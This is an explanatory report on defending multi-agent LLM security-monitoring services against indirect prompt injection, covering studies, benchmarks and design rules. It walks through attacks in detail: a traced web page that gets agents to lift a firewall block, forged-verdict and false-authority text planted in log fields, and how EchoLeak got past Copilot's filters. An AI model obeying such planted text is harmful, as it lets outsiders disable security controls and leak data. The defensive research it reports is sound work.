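# Securing multi-agent LLM monitoring systems against prompt injection: tool restrictions, quarantine of retrieved text and separated memory

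## What LLM-assisted monitoring is and how retrieved text can hijack it

LLM-assisted monitoring is the use of large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) to monitor an organisation's computers and follow news about threats to them. Such a system collects logs, alerts, security advisories and web reports, extracts the relevant facts, compares them with internal records and reports the result to staff. Some systems also act on what they find, for instance by blocking an internet address. Outsiders write much of the text these systems process, so an attacker can plant instructions in it, and the model may carry them out with whatever access the organisation has given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

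### What the systems do

Most of this work happens in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that look for intrusions and respond to them. Language models appeal to these teams because they have so many alerts to handle. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports tens of thousands a day, of which only a small fraction are genuine attacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. It identifies 15 uses for language models, some in daily operation and some only hoped for. Almost all the interviewees found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence (reports about attackers and their methods). One team had put automated report writing into production. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated parts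 of incident response, such as sorting the alerts that fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

Most interviewees still wanted a person to check a model's output before it takes effect. All the interviewees had already used LLMs and had volunteered to talk about them, so SOC staff in general are probably no more willing to skip that check.

The published designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) runs targeted queries on the logs, extracts indicators of compromise (addresses, file fingerprints and other traces of an intrusion), maps them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and only then has a model write the report. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), the model chooses log queries itself and interprets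 the results. This makes it an agent, a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a log search, a web fetch or a change to a blocking rule.

Several agents can also share the work. In Wei and colleagues' system, one agent analyses behaviour, others gather evidence from outside systems and another does the reasoning and makes a decision. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Cognitive SOC, whose triage, enrichment and narrative agents turn raw alerts into written accounts with sources. According to another survey, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), such teams divide the work as human incident responders do, which reduces the factual errors and lost context that occur with a single model.

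How well LLM-assisted monitoring works depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, distinguish read-only tools from tools that make changes. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve and diagnose, but much weaker evidence for agents that alter configurations.

### A running example

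A hypothetical monitoring service takes in 10,000 items a day: 7,000 alerts with log lines attached, 1,500 advisories and threat-feed entries, 1,000 web pages and 500 emailed reports. It has five agents and 12 tools. Seven of the tools retrieve information: they fetch a web page, read the feeds and the reports mailbox, read the alert queue, search logs, look up a machine in the asset list, look up a past case, and read the shared memory. The other five are for writing to that memory, publishing a briefing, sending an email, changing a blocking rule, and cutting a machine off from the network.

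| Agent | Job | What it reads | Tools the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Gathers new items and stores their full text | Alerts, log lines, feeds, emails, web pages | Fetch page, read feeds and mailbox, read alerts, write memory |
| Extractor | Picks out addresses, names, dates and claims | The full text of every stored item | Read memory, write memory |
| Correlator | Matches those facts with internal records | The extractor's notes, logs, asset list, past cases | Search logs, look up asset, look up case, read memory, write memory |
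| Reporter | Writes the daily briefing | Notes from the other agents | Read memory, publish briefing, send email |
| Responder | Adds and lifts blocks, isolates machines | Notes from the other agents | Read memory, change blocking rule, isolate machine |

In the undefended version, nothing enforces the right-hand column. The developers gave the whole service one account because it was quickest, so each of the five agents can call all 12 tools. That allows 60 pairings of agent and tool, of which the jobs need 17. The agents also share a single memory, where any agent can read or overwrite any note, and there is no record of where the notes' contents came from. The responder acts without waiting for a person. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed would object to this, with good reason.

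### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Conventional software keeps commands apart from data, so a customer database can hold the word "delete" in a name field without deleting anything. A language model has one input, the context window, the text it works from at a given moment. The operator's standing instructions, the current request, a retrieved web page and the results of earlier steps arrive there as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Nothing in the sequence verifiably marks which passages carry authority. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

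Developers label each passage with a role tag, which marks it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models not to obey commands in tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models represent these tags internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same, the probes could learn only the trace left by the tag itself. The researchers then took text written in the style of a user and tagged it as tool output.

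The text was tagged as tool output, but its style overrode the tag. Across four models, the probes gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" never more than 20 per cent. This confusion also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where they measured the most.

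The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. Plain injected commands succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time against all but one of the models that Ye and colleagues tested as agents. Their explanation is that training has taught models to recognise common attacks. This differs from recognising where a passage came from, and it gives little protection against unfamiliar wording. Either ability could produce a low success rate for familiar attacks, so such a result can't reassure an operator much.

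One defense is to put retrieved text between delimiters and tell the model to ignore any commands there. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates this as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. The warning is itself text in the same sequence as the retrieved content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even perfectly separating instructions from data would leave a gap, because false data can still end up in the arguments of a tool call. For example, if a web report falsely lists a business partner's address as hostile, a responder that relies on the report will block the partner even though the report contains no instruction.

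### Direct and indirect injection

In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack", by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" that September. This was direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and enters text that overrides the developer's instructions to the model.

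*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which someone with no direct access to the system plants instructions in content that the model later retrieves for another user. The paper demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. Text on a web page could steer the chatbot even when it was invisible to the person viewing the page. The paper likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The definition has since shifted slightly towards agents. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), which Greshake co-authored, refers to malicious instructions in untrusted data that trigger dangerous actions. In this report, untrusted text means any text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered.

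Employees set the tasks in a monitoring service, so direct injection is a smaller worry than indirect injection, which is unusually easy here. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that attackers write many of the fields in a security log. Recording an attack therefore also delivers the planted text. Practitioners know about the danger. Thurner and colleagues did not include prompt injection in the list of risks they asked interviewees about, but the interviewees kept raising it.

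### From a web page to a changed blocking rule

Suppose the example service is blocking an internet address from which an attacker controls stolen machines, and the attacker wants the block gone.

1. The attacker publishes a web page that looks like a research note on a current malware campaign. Most of it is accurate. One passage, worded as guidance for whoever processes the note, directs them to record the address as harmless and lift any block on it.
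2. The collector fetches the page along with the day's other web pages and stores the full text in the shared memory.
3. The extractor loads that text into its context, beneath the operator's instruction to pick out facts. It writes the list of addresses and file names that it should write. It also follows the planted passage and adds a note that the address is cleared and the block can go.
4. The correlator reads the note, finds a past case that mentions the address and adds the case number. The claim now has an internal reference, and no trace remains of the stranger's web page.
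5. The responder reads the note and calls the tool that changes blocking rules, with the attacker's address as the argument. The firewall checks the service's credentials, which are valid, and lifts the block. The next briefing lists the change as routine housekeeping.
6. The note stays in memory. If an analyst restores the block a week later, the responder may come across the note and lift it again.

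Whether the attack succeeds depends on the model's susceptibility at the third step. After that, the service works as designed, and each agent handles notes from other agents normally. Xu and colleagues make the general point that safe behavior by each agent does not make the group safe. They describe the responder's role with an old computer security term, "confused deputy", which means a component with legitimate authority that an outsider steers into misusing that authority. The planted passage could also have sent the extractor straight to the blocking rule, because the extractor can call all 12 tools.

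The trace is an illustration, and how often a real extractor would comply depends on the model, the task and the wording. Researchers have described the parts of this attack before, though. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could persist across sessions once a model copied it into memory. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu built a prototype network-monitoring agent in *Securing Agentic AI* (2025). Their table of threats to it includes an injected log entry that shifts the anomaly threshold and a spoofed trigger that causes a malicious firewall update.

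Xiang and colleagues sort defences by whether they operate inside the model, on the text going in and out, or on the system around the model. The defences that matter most here work largely on the surrounding system, which is useful because some planted text is likely to get past the model. A tool firewall sits outside the agent and allows, changes or refuses each tool call under that agent's own rules. It interrupts the attack at the call that lifts the block. Quarantine keeps untrusted text away from every agent that holds consequential tools, and it interrupts the attack between the collector's fetch and the extractor's reading. Compartmentalised memory divides stored notes by agent, task or trust level, with separate rules for writing and reading. It interrupts the attack where the extractor's note reaches the responder and where that note survives into the following week.

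### Three measures

Judging whether a defence is worth having requires three numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of those tasks it completes while an attack is present.

The measures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 629 attack cases. Its definition of utility under attack is stricter, because a task counts only if the agent completes it without any harmful side effect. If the example service delivers a correct briefing but also lifts the attacker's block, the briefing is a success under the looser definition and a failure under AgentDojo's. Anyone comparing published figures needs to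 check which definition the researchers used.

*CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, shows that a guard that blocks attacks can also stop the agent from finishing legitimate tasks, which the attack success rate alone doesn't measure. Its evaluation ran each of 32 AgentDojo tasks clean and then under each of two fixed attacks, for 64 attacked runs. With no guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 clean tasks. The attacker succeeded in 16 of the 64 attacked runs, and the agent still finished the legitimate task in 42 of them. A guard that matched fixed text patterns reduced the attacker's successes to zero, but it also reduced the finished tasks under attack from 42 to 18. Another guard, S1, held the attacker to 4 successes but cut completed clean tasks from 23 to 13. With the S2 guard, the attacker succeeded only twice and the agent still completed 22 clean tasks.

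The pattern matcher wins if only attack success counts, but a service that refused every task would tie with it. In monitoring, lost utility also weakens security, because the unfinished task may be the alert about a real intrusion. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, for reporting attack success without measuring utility, which means nobody can use it to see how much utility a defence loses. The *CT0* evaluation found zero attack success, but it tested only two attacks, both of which its designers fixed in advance. An adaptive attack, designed or refined with knowledge of the defence, might do better.

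## Finding out who can write what the agents read

Securing a monitoring system starts with an inventory of its inputs. It records who can write each piece of text that reaches an agent, how hard it would be for an attacker to write it, and which agents read it. Without this inventory, a team can't tell which agents need protection from which text, and it tends to spend money on guarding web pages while logs reach the agents unchecked.

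### Listing the inputs

The inventory has to list individual fields, because one record often has several writers. In an alert, the timestamp and the rule name come from the organisation's own software, but the user-agent string, a short text a browser sends to identify itself, comes from whoever made the request, and the server copies it into the log. Most organisations treat the whole alert as internal data because their own software produced it.

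The procedure has four steps.

1. List every tool that returns text to an agent and every store that an agent reads. The example service has seven such tools.
2. Break down what each one returns into fields, working from the raw text that the model receives.
3. For each field, write down the least trusted person who can affect its contents and what doing so would cost them.
4. Follow the field through the system and note every agent that reads it, including agents that get a copy from another agent.

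The second step specifies raw text because what staff see on a screen can differ from what the model receives. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists ways to hide text from people, including white lettering on a white background, one-pixel fonts and comments in a page's source code. An analyst who opens the page in a browser would not see text hidden in these ways.

For the example service, the inventory looks like this. The last column gives the agents whose jobs involve reading the field.

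| Input field | Who can write to it | Cost to an attacker | Agents that read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent strings, requested addresses and form contents in web logs | Anyone who can reach a public server | One web request | Collector, extractor, correlator |
| Usernames tried at a login page | Anyone who can reach the page | One failed login | Collector, extractor, correlator |
| DNS names (the names that machines look up to find an address) | Anyone who can get an internal machine to look up a name | A domain, and a link that somebody opens | Collector, extractor, correlator |
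| Emailed reports | Anyone who knows the mailbox address | One email that passes the spam filter | Collector, extractor |
| Support tickets quoted in past cases | Customers, and anyone else who can open a ticket | One ticket, then a wait until a case quotes it | Correlator |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can comment there | A page that the collector will fetch | Collector, extractor |
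| Shared threat feeds | Members of the sharing group | Membership, or a stolen member account | Collector, extractor |
| Vendor advisories | The vendor's staff, and outsiders whom they quote | Usually a break-in at the vendor | Collector, extractor |
| Machine names in the asset list | Staff, and anyone who controls a listed machine | Control of one machine | Correlator |
| Notes in the shared memory | All five agents, and through them everyone above | Nothing further | Extractor, correlator, reporter, responder |

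All four daily streams contain untrusted text, and the largest is the easiest to write to, since any of the 7,000 alerts may include a field that a stranger filled in. An organisation that trusted internal sources and distrusted external ones would therefore trust the sources that account for most of its exposure.

A designer is most likely to miss the correlator's rows. In the attack traced earlier, the planted instruction reached the correlator through the extractor's notes. But the correlator also reads user-agent strings directly when it searches the logs, and customers' words when it looks up a past case. Shielding it from web pages would leave both routes open.

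McHugh uses the word "carrier" for the harmless-looking text that transports an instruction, and points out that a carrier has to be relevant enough for the system to retrieve it. That is a real obstacle to planting a web page but hardly affects planting a log entry, because the service collects log entries automatically. Feeds and advisories, at the other end of the table, are hard to corrupt, but a single false entry reaches every subscriber, so an attacker with many targets can still find the effort worthwhile. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* describes one open-source sharing platform, MISP, that thousands of organisations use.

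### What an attacker might want

Besides knowing who can write a field, we need to know what they could gain by doing so. For a monitoring service, there are five possible aims, each shown here with a case from the example.

- A wrong judgement: the extractor records a real intrusion as a routine scan.
- An unauthorised action: the responder lifts the block on an attacker's address.
- A data leak: the reporter emails a list of internal machines to an outsider.
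- A lasting change to memory: a note that an address is harmless stays in the shared memory and misleads agents for weeks.
- Spread to other agents: the extractor copies the planted passage into its notes, and the correlator obeys it as well.

McHugh's classification of prompt injection in general also includes reconnaissance and denial of service. Reconnaissance, such as getting an agent to list its tools, is usually preparation for one of the five. Flooding an agent with text until it misses an alert amounts to a wrong judgement by omission. Attackers can also pursue several aims in sequence, as in McHugh's example of a campaign that first stops a security team's agent from escalating alerts and then takes the data.

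Safety training helps less against these aims than one might expect. McHugh distinguishes attacks that have to overcome a model's refusals from attacks that use permissions the agent already has. Lifting blocks is part of the responder's normal work, and calling alerts harmless is part of the extractor's, so a request to do either doesn't look like something a model should refuse.

The first aim, a wrong judgement, requires no tool. Even if the extractor had none of its 12 tools and its answer were passed to a person by hand, a planted passage could still cause it to describe an intrusion as routine traffic. The analyst then closes the alert, and the intruder gains time. A tool firewall can't stop this because there is no tool call to check. A false report that contains no instructions can have the same effect. A read-only system is therefore still vulnerable to injection. Of the attacker's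 aims, this is the one that researchers have measured most directly on security logs.

### A test on security logs

Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang published *Poisoning the Watchtower* in May 2026. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, the job of a security analyst with no tools. The model had to summarise each log, recommend a response, or label it benign, suspicious or malicious. The attacker in their scenario has no password or inside access, and knows only that a language model will read the logs at some point.

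For each condition they generated 200 logs, of which 120 recorded attacks such as database injection, password guessing and data smuggled out in DNS lookups. They appended a planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious log and left the 80 harmless logs alone. The planted texts came in four classes:

- direct overrides, which tell the model to disregard its instructions
- false claims of authority, which pose as a remark by the security team
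- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- text dressed up to look encoded.

The study ran every class against each of four setups. In the first, the model received the logs as plain text with no protection. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that field contents are untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords before the model saw them. The fourth kept the tags and the warning, dropped the filter and limited the model's output to fixed labels or ready-made sentences. With four classes and three tasks, this made 48 conditions.

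Direct overrides never got the model to label a malicious log benign, and text that looked encoded failed at every task. These failures also serve as a rough control, since they show that the model could recognise the attacks when the planted text did not influence it. The other two classes succeeded much more often, and the table gives the percentage of malicious logs on which they did. Success means that the model labelled the log benign, wrote a summary that hid or played down the attack, or advised doing nothing.

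| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags and warning | Keyword filter added | Fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Labelling, forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Response, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Response, forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |
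| Average over all classes and tasks | 26.6 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

Summaries are the weak point, and security teams mostly want the technology for summarising. Forged structure succeeded in 96 per cent of undefended summaries, but the model did not explicitly call the log benign in any of that condition's outputs. It left the attack out, softened the description or concluded that nobody needed to act, so an output check that looks for the word "benign" would have caught almost nothing.

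The fall in the average success rate from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent makes the defences look more effective than they are, because half of the planted texts in that average belong to classes that rarely work and that an attacker would soon stop using. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average success rate falls from about 50 to about 23 per cent. An attacker who knew to use forged structure against summaries would still get 38 per cent of planted texts past the fixed outputs.

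Adding a restriction doesn't always help either. False authority succeeded on 15 per cent of labels with tags and a warning, but on 33 per cent once the researchers also limited the outputs to a fixed list. The gap is larger than the study's margin of error of 7 to 9 points. An agent limited to a fixed list can still pick the wrong answer, and Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction tips doubtful cases towards benign when the false claim has already influenced the model's reading. That's plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

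The study was limited to one small, already old model, deliberately simple defences, and synthetic logs without the truncation and clutter of real ones. Because the attacker never saw a result and couldn't use it to improve the wording, the figures are probably too low for a determined opponent. The study also gives no error rate for the 80 harmless logs, so readers can't tell how much each defence reduced benign utility.

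The researchers also built a simulated analyst, with no language model in it, and set its behaviour from earlier published findings on prompt injection. The simulation predicted that direct overrides would succeed on 92 per cent of undefended labels, but none did with the real model. Success rates can go badly out of date, and the researchers recommend repeating the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. Their test kit generates the logs and scores the results, so a security team could run it on its own model.

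### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is less published evidence of real attacks, and most of it concerns web pages. In April 2026 Google described a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion public pages. The researchers searched for phrases typical of known injections, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and then checked the results by hand.

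Most of the initial matches were harmless research papers, blog posts and teaching material about prompt injection. This matters for a monitoring service because it reads that kind of page. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, requests about how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and others told the agent to delete the user's files. Google judged them crude, unlikely to succeed, and mostly the work of individual site owners experimenting.

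The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count, so the rise could be from a very low base. The method also favours crude attacks because it searches for well-known phrases. An injection that makes a false claim of authority, a style that did well on gpt-4o-mini, might contain none of them. The archive leaves out most social media and holds no emails or logs. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both Google's work and research by the security company Forcepoint, which found no sophisticated campaigns either. Forcepoint's researchers did find the same injection templates on several domains, and they take this as a sign of organised tooling.

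At least one attacker has already targeted AI security analysis. McHugh discusses a malware sample, documented by the security company Check Point, that contained text meant to make an AI analyst declare the file harmless. Causing that wrong judgement would have required no channel back to the attacker. McHugh describes similar attacks on alert triage as likely but not yet documented.

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it from the findings of the security firm Aim Security. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the system retrieves the email along with internal files. The planted text leads the model to put internal data in the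 web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything.

The attack got past three Microsoft defences. The email's wording got past a classifier trained to spot injections, and an unusual link format got past a filter that removed outside links. The third defence allowed images only from approved domains, but the attack used a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list. According to McHugh, the email also repeated its instructions under many topic headings so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions.

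Aim Security built a working version of EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711, lists exploitation as "none" and the attack as automatable (reproduced in GCVE, 2025). Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to cause data theft in a production AI system, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it.

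Copilot could not send email by itself, but the data still left through the way the software displayed an answer. The inventory would therefore benefit from a column for where each agent's output goes and whether any program loads links or images in it. In the example service, the reporter's daily briefing needs that check even if the organisation removes the reporter's email tool. ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, would have been even harder to notice. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring could have missed it.

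### How well current models resist

Pandey and Bhujang tested a weak model, and current models resist injection far better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives the attacker's chance of success as 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. The figures for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes.

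Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it says it funds independently. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of its results, which the table lists beside Anthropic's. The two sets of results may not come from identical attacks, so small differences between them mean little.

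| Model | Attacker's success within 15 attacks | Who ran or published the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

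Therefore, only some newer models resist injection. Open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own machines, generally did worse in Gray Swan's tests. Security teams that don't want to send their logs to an outside company have a reason to choose these models.

Progress on direct injection also doesn't guarantee progress on indirect injection. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model trained to find injections that work on its other models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that training against it gave GPT-5.6 Sol six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a direct injection benchmark. On the indirect benchmark in Anthropic's card, the same two models scored practically the same, at 20.0 and 20.8 per cent. The tests differ, and Anthropic is a competitor, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would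 misjudge a service that reads strangers' text. OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol, given by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, also show a gap, with 99.99 per cent robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about all such scores. The company says its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, yet its earlier models are highly vulnerable to GPT-Red.

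The setting matters as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the chance of a successful attack was 17.8 per cent with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200, as VentureBeat reported from the system card. Added safeguards can change the result just as much. With Opus 4.8 controlling a browser, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5 per cent succeeded with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, but that result applies to Anthropic's own software. An organisation that calls the model from its own code should find out which of those safeguards it gets.

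But a service that reads 10,000 items a day has a strong incentive to use a cheap model for most of them. Anthropic's cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely matches the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) adds that it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of the remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, which a log reader doesn't need, so choosing Haiku here may add little risk.

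The biggest gap in this evidence is how often an injection leads the agent to a wrong judgement. Anthropic's benchmark covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and in such tests the attacker typically wants the agent to do something it shouldn't. The figures don't measure how often Opus 5 would leave an intrusion out of a summary because a log field contained a forged verdict. It would very likely do better than gpt-4o-mini, but we can only guess by how much until somebody runs the test.

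### What the remaining rate means at 10,000 items a day

The success rate applies only to items that carry an attack, so the number of hijacked items also depends on how many of the day's items are planted. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, 10,000 items would yield about 20 hijacked ones only if all 10,000 were planted. The table multiplies three possible numbers of planted items by three of the rates above. The rates come from different tests, so the columns show only orders of magnitude.

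| Planted items a day | At 0.2% (Opus 5, one attempt) | At 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | At 11.8% (gpt-4o-mini, fixed outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One success in 50 days | Two a week | About one a day |
| 100 | One in 5 days | About three a day | About 12 a day |
| 1,000 | Two a day | About 29 a day | About 118 a day |

No one has published a count of planted items reaching a real monitoring service. If these services resemble the web, most of them probably see few planted items today, and crude ones. But the attacker decides how many to send, and so which row of the table applies. A simple script can send 1,000 web requests in a minute or so, each with a different planted text in its user-agent string, and every request that triggers an alert goes into the queue. Choosing a better model moves the service one or two columns to the left, but the attacker can cancel that gain with almost no effort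 by sending more planted items, which moves the service down the table.

Real successes would also come in clusters. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2 per cent chance, 15 attempts would succeed 3.0 per cent of the time, but the measured rate is 2.0 per cent. Some attacks or scenarios evidently work repeatedly while others never do. An operator might see no incidents for months and then many in one afternoon, once somebody finds a wording that works. Attackers can sometimes tell that a wording has worked because the service lifts the block on their address and they can connect again.

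The companies that build these models don't claim that the rate will reach zero. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. McHugh cites the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the residual risk may never go away. A designer should therefore assume that some planted text will succeed and examine what an attacker could do through it. In the undefended example service, an attacker who succeeded once against the extractor could change a blocking rule, isolate a machine or have the asset list emailed to a stranger.

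## Dividing the work so that no agent holds too much

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains whatever that agent can see and do. Designers therefore limit what a successful injection can gain when they choose which data and tools to combine in one agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output also shouldn't leak data through an embedded link or steer another agent later on.

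In the example service, one set of credentials gives access to everything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

### Two rules for what to keep apart

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one capability prevents this attack, but external communication is hard to remove completely because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A single tool can also supply all three capabilities, as with a connector for the code-hosting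 site GitHub that could read strangers' bug reports, open private code and submit changes that exposed it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
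- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context window, the agent shouldn't run on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web without internal access, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

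The trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't cover an attacker who gets a block lifted. Meta's rule also covers the responder, because its third property includes any change of state. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed that addition but soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent without private data can still do harm by changing things. For example, an agent that could change blocking rules but had never seen a log might cut off a business partner because of an instruction on a web page.

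Whether that agent also has property B depends on whether the firewall counts as a sensitive system. For monitoring, the safest reading is that any tool that alters a security control gives an agent both B and C, so that agent can't also read untrusted text without supervision. Neither rule prevents a wrong judgement, and Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the outcomes its rule doesn't address.

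### Which of the five agents break the rule

With one shared account, each of the five agents has all three properties. Giving each agent only the tools its job needs would still leave the following combinations.

| Agent | A: untrusted text | B: sensitive data or systems | C: changes or outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | All four daily streams | Alerts and log lines | Web requests, notes |
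| Extractor | Full text of every item | Alerts and log lines | Notes only |
| Correlator | Log fields, customers' tickets, notes | Logs, asset list, past cases | Notes only |
| Reporter | Notes based on the items | Notes about internal machines | Briefing, email |
| Responder | Notes based on the items | Firewall and network controls | Blocks, isolation |

The collector breaks the rule because it reads internal alerts and also fetches web pages, and the URLs it requests can carry data out. The reporter can email the information it has about internal machines. The responder breaks the rule most clearly, because it acts on notes that contain strangers' claims.

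The extractor and correlator break the rule only if writing to the shared memory counts as changing state, which Meta's wording leaves open. Writing should count whenever another agent acts on the notes. In the attack traced earlier, the extractor only wrote a note, and that was enough to get the block lifted. On this reading, all five agents break the rule.

### Six ways to arrange the work

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that limit what planted text can reach. Each one gives up some flexibility.

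- Action selector: the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. Text in the results can't influence it, but it can't react to what an action finds either.
- Plan-then-execute: the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Planted text can't add a call, though it can still change the data passed to one.
- Map-reduce: a separate model instance without dangerous tools processes each document, and a second step combines the restricted results.
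- Dual LLM: a privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them under placeholder names, so the privileged model can use an address without reading it.
- Code-then-execute: the model writes a complete program that specifies every tool call and every use of a quarantined model. It is a more formal version of plan-then-execute, and planted text can still alter the content that the program handles.
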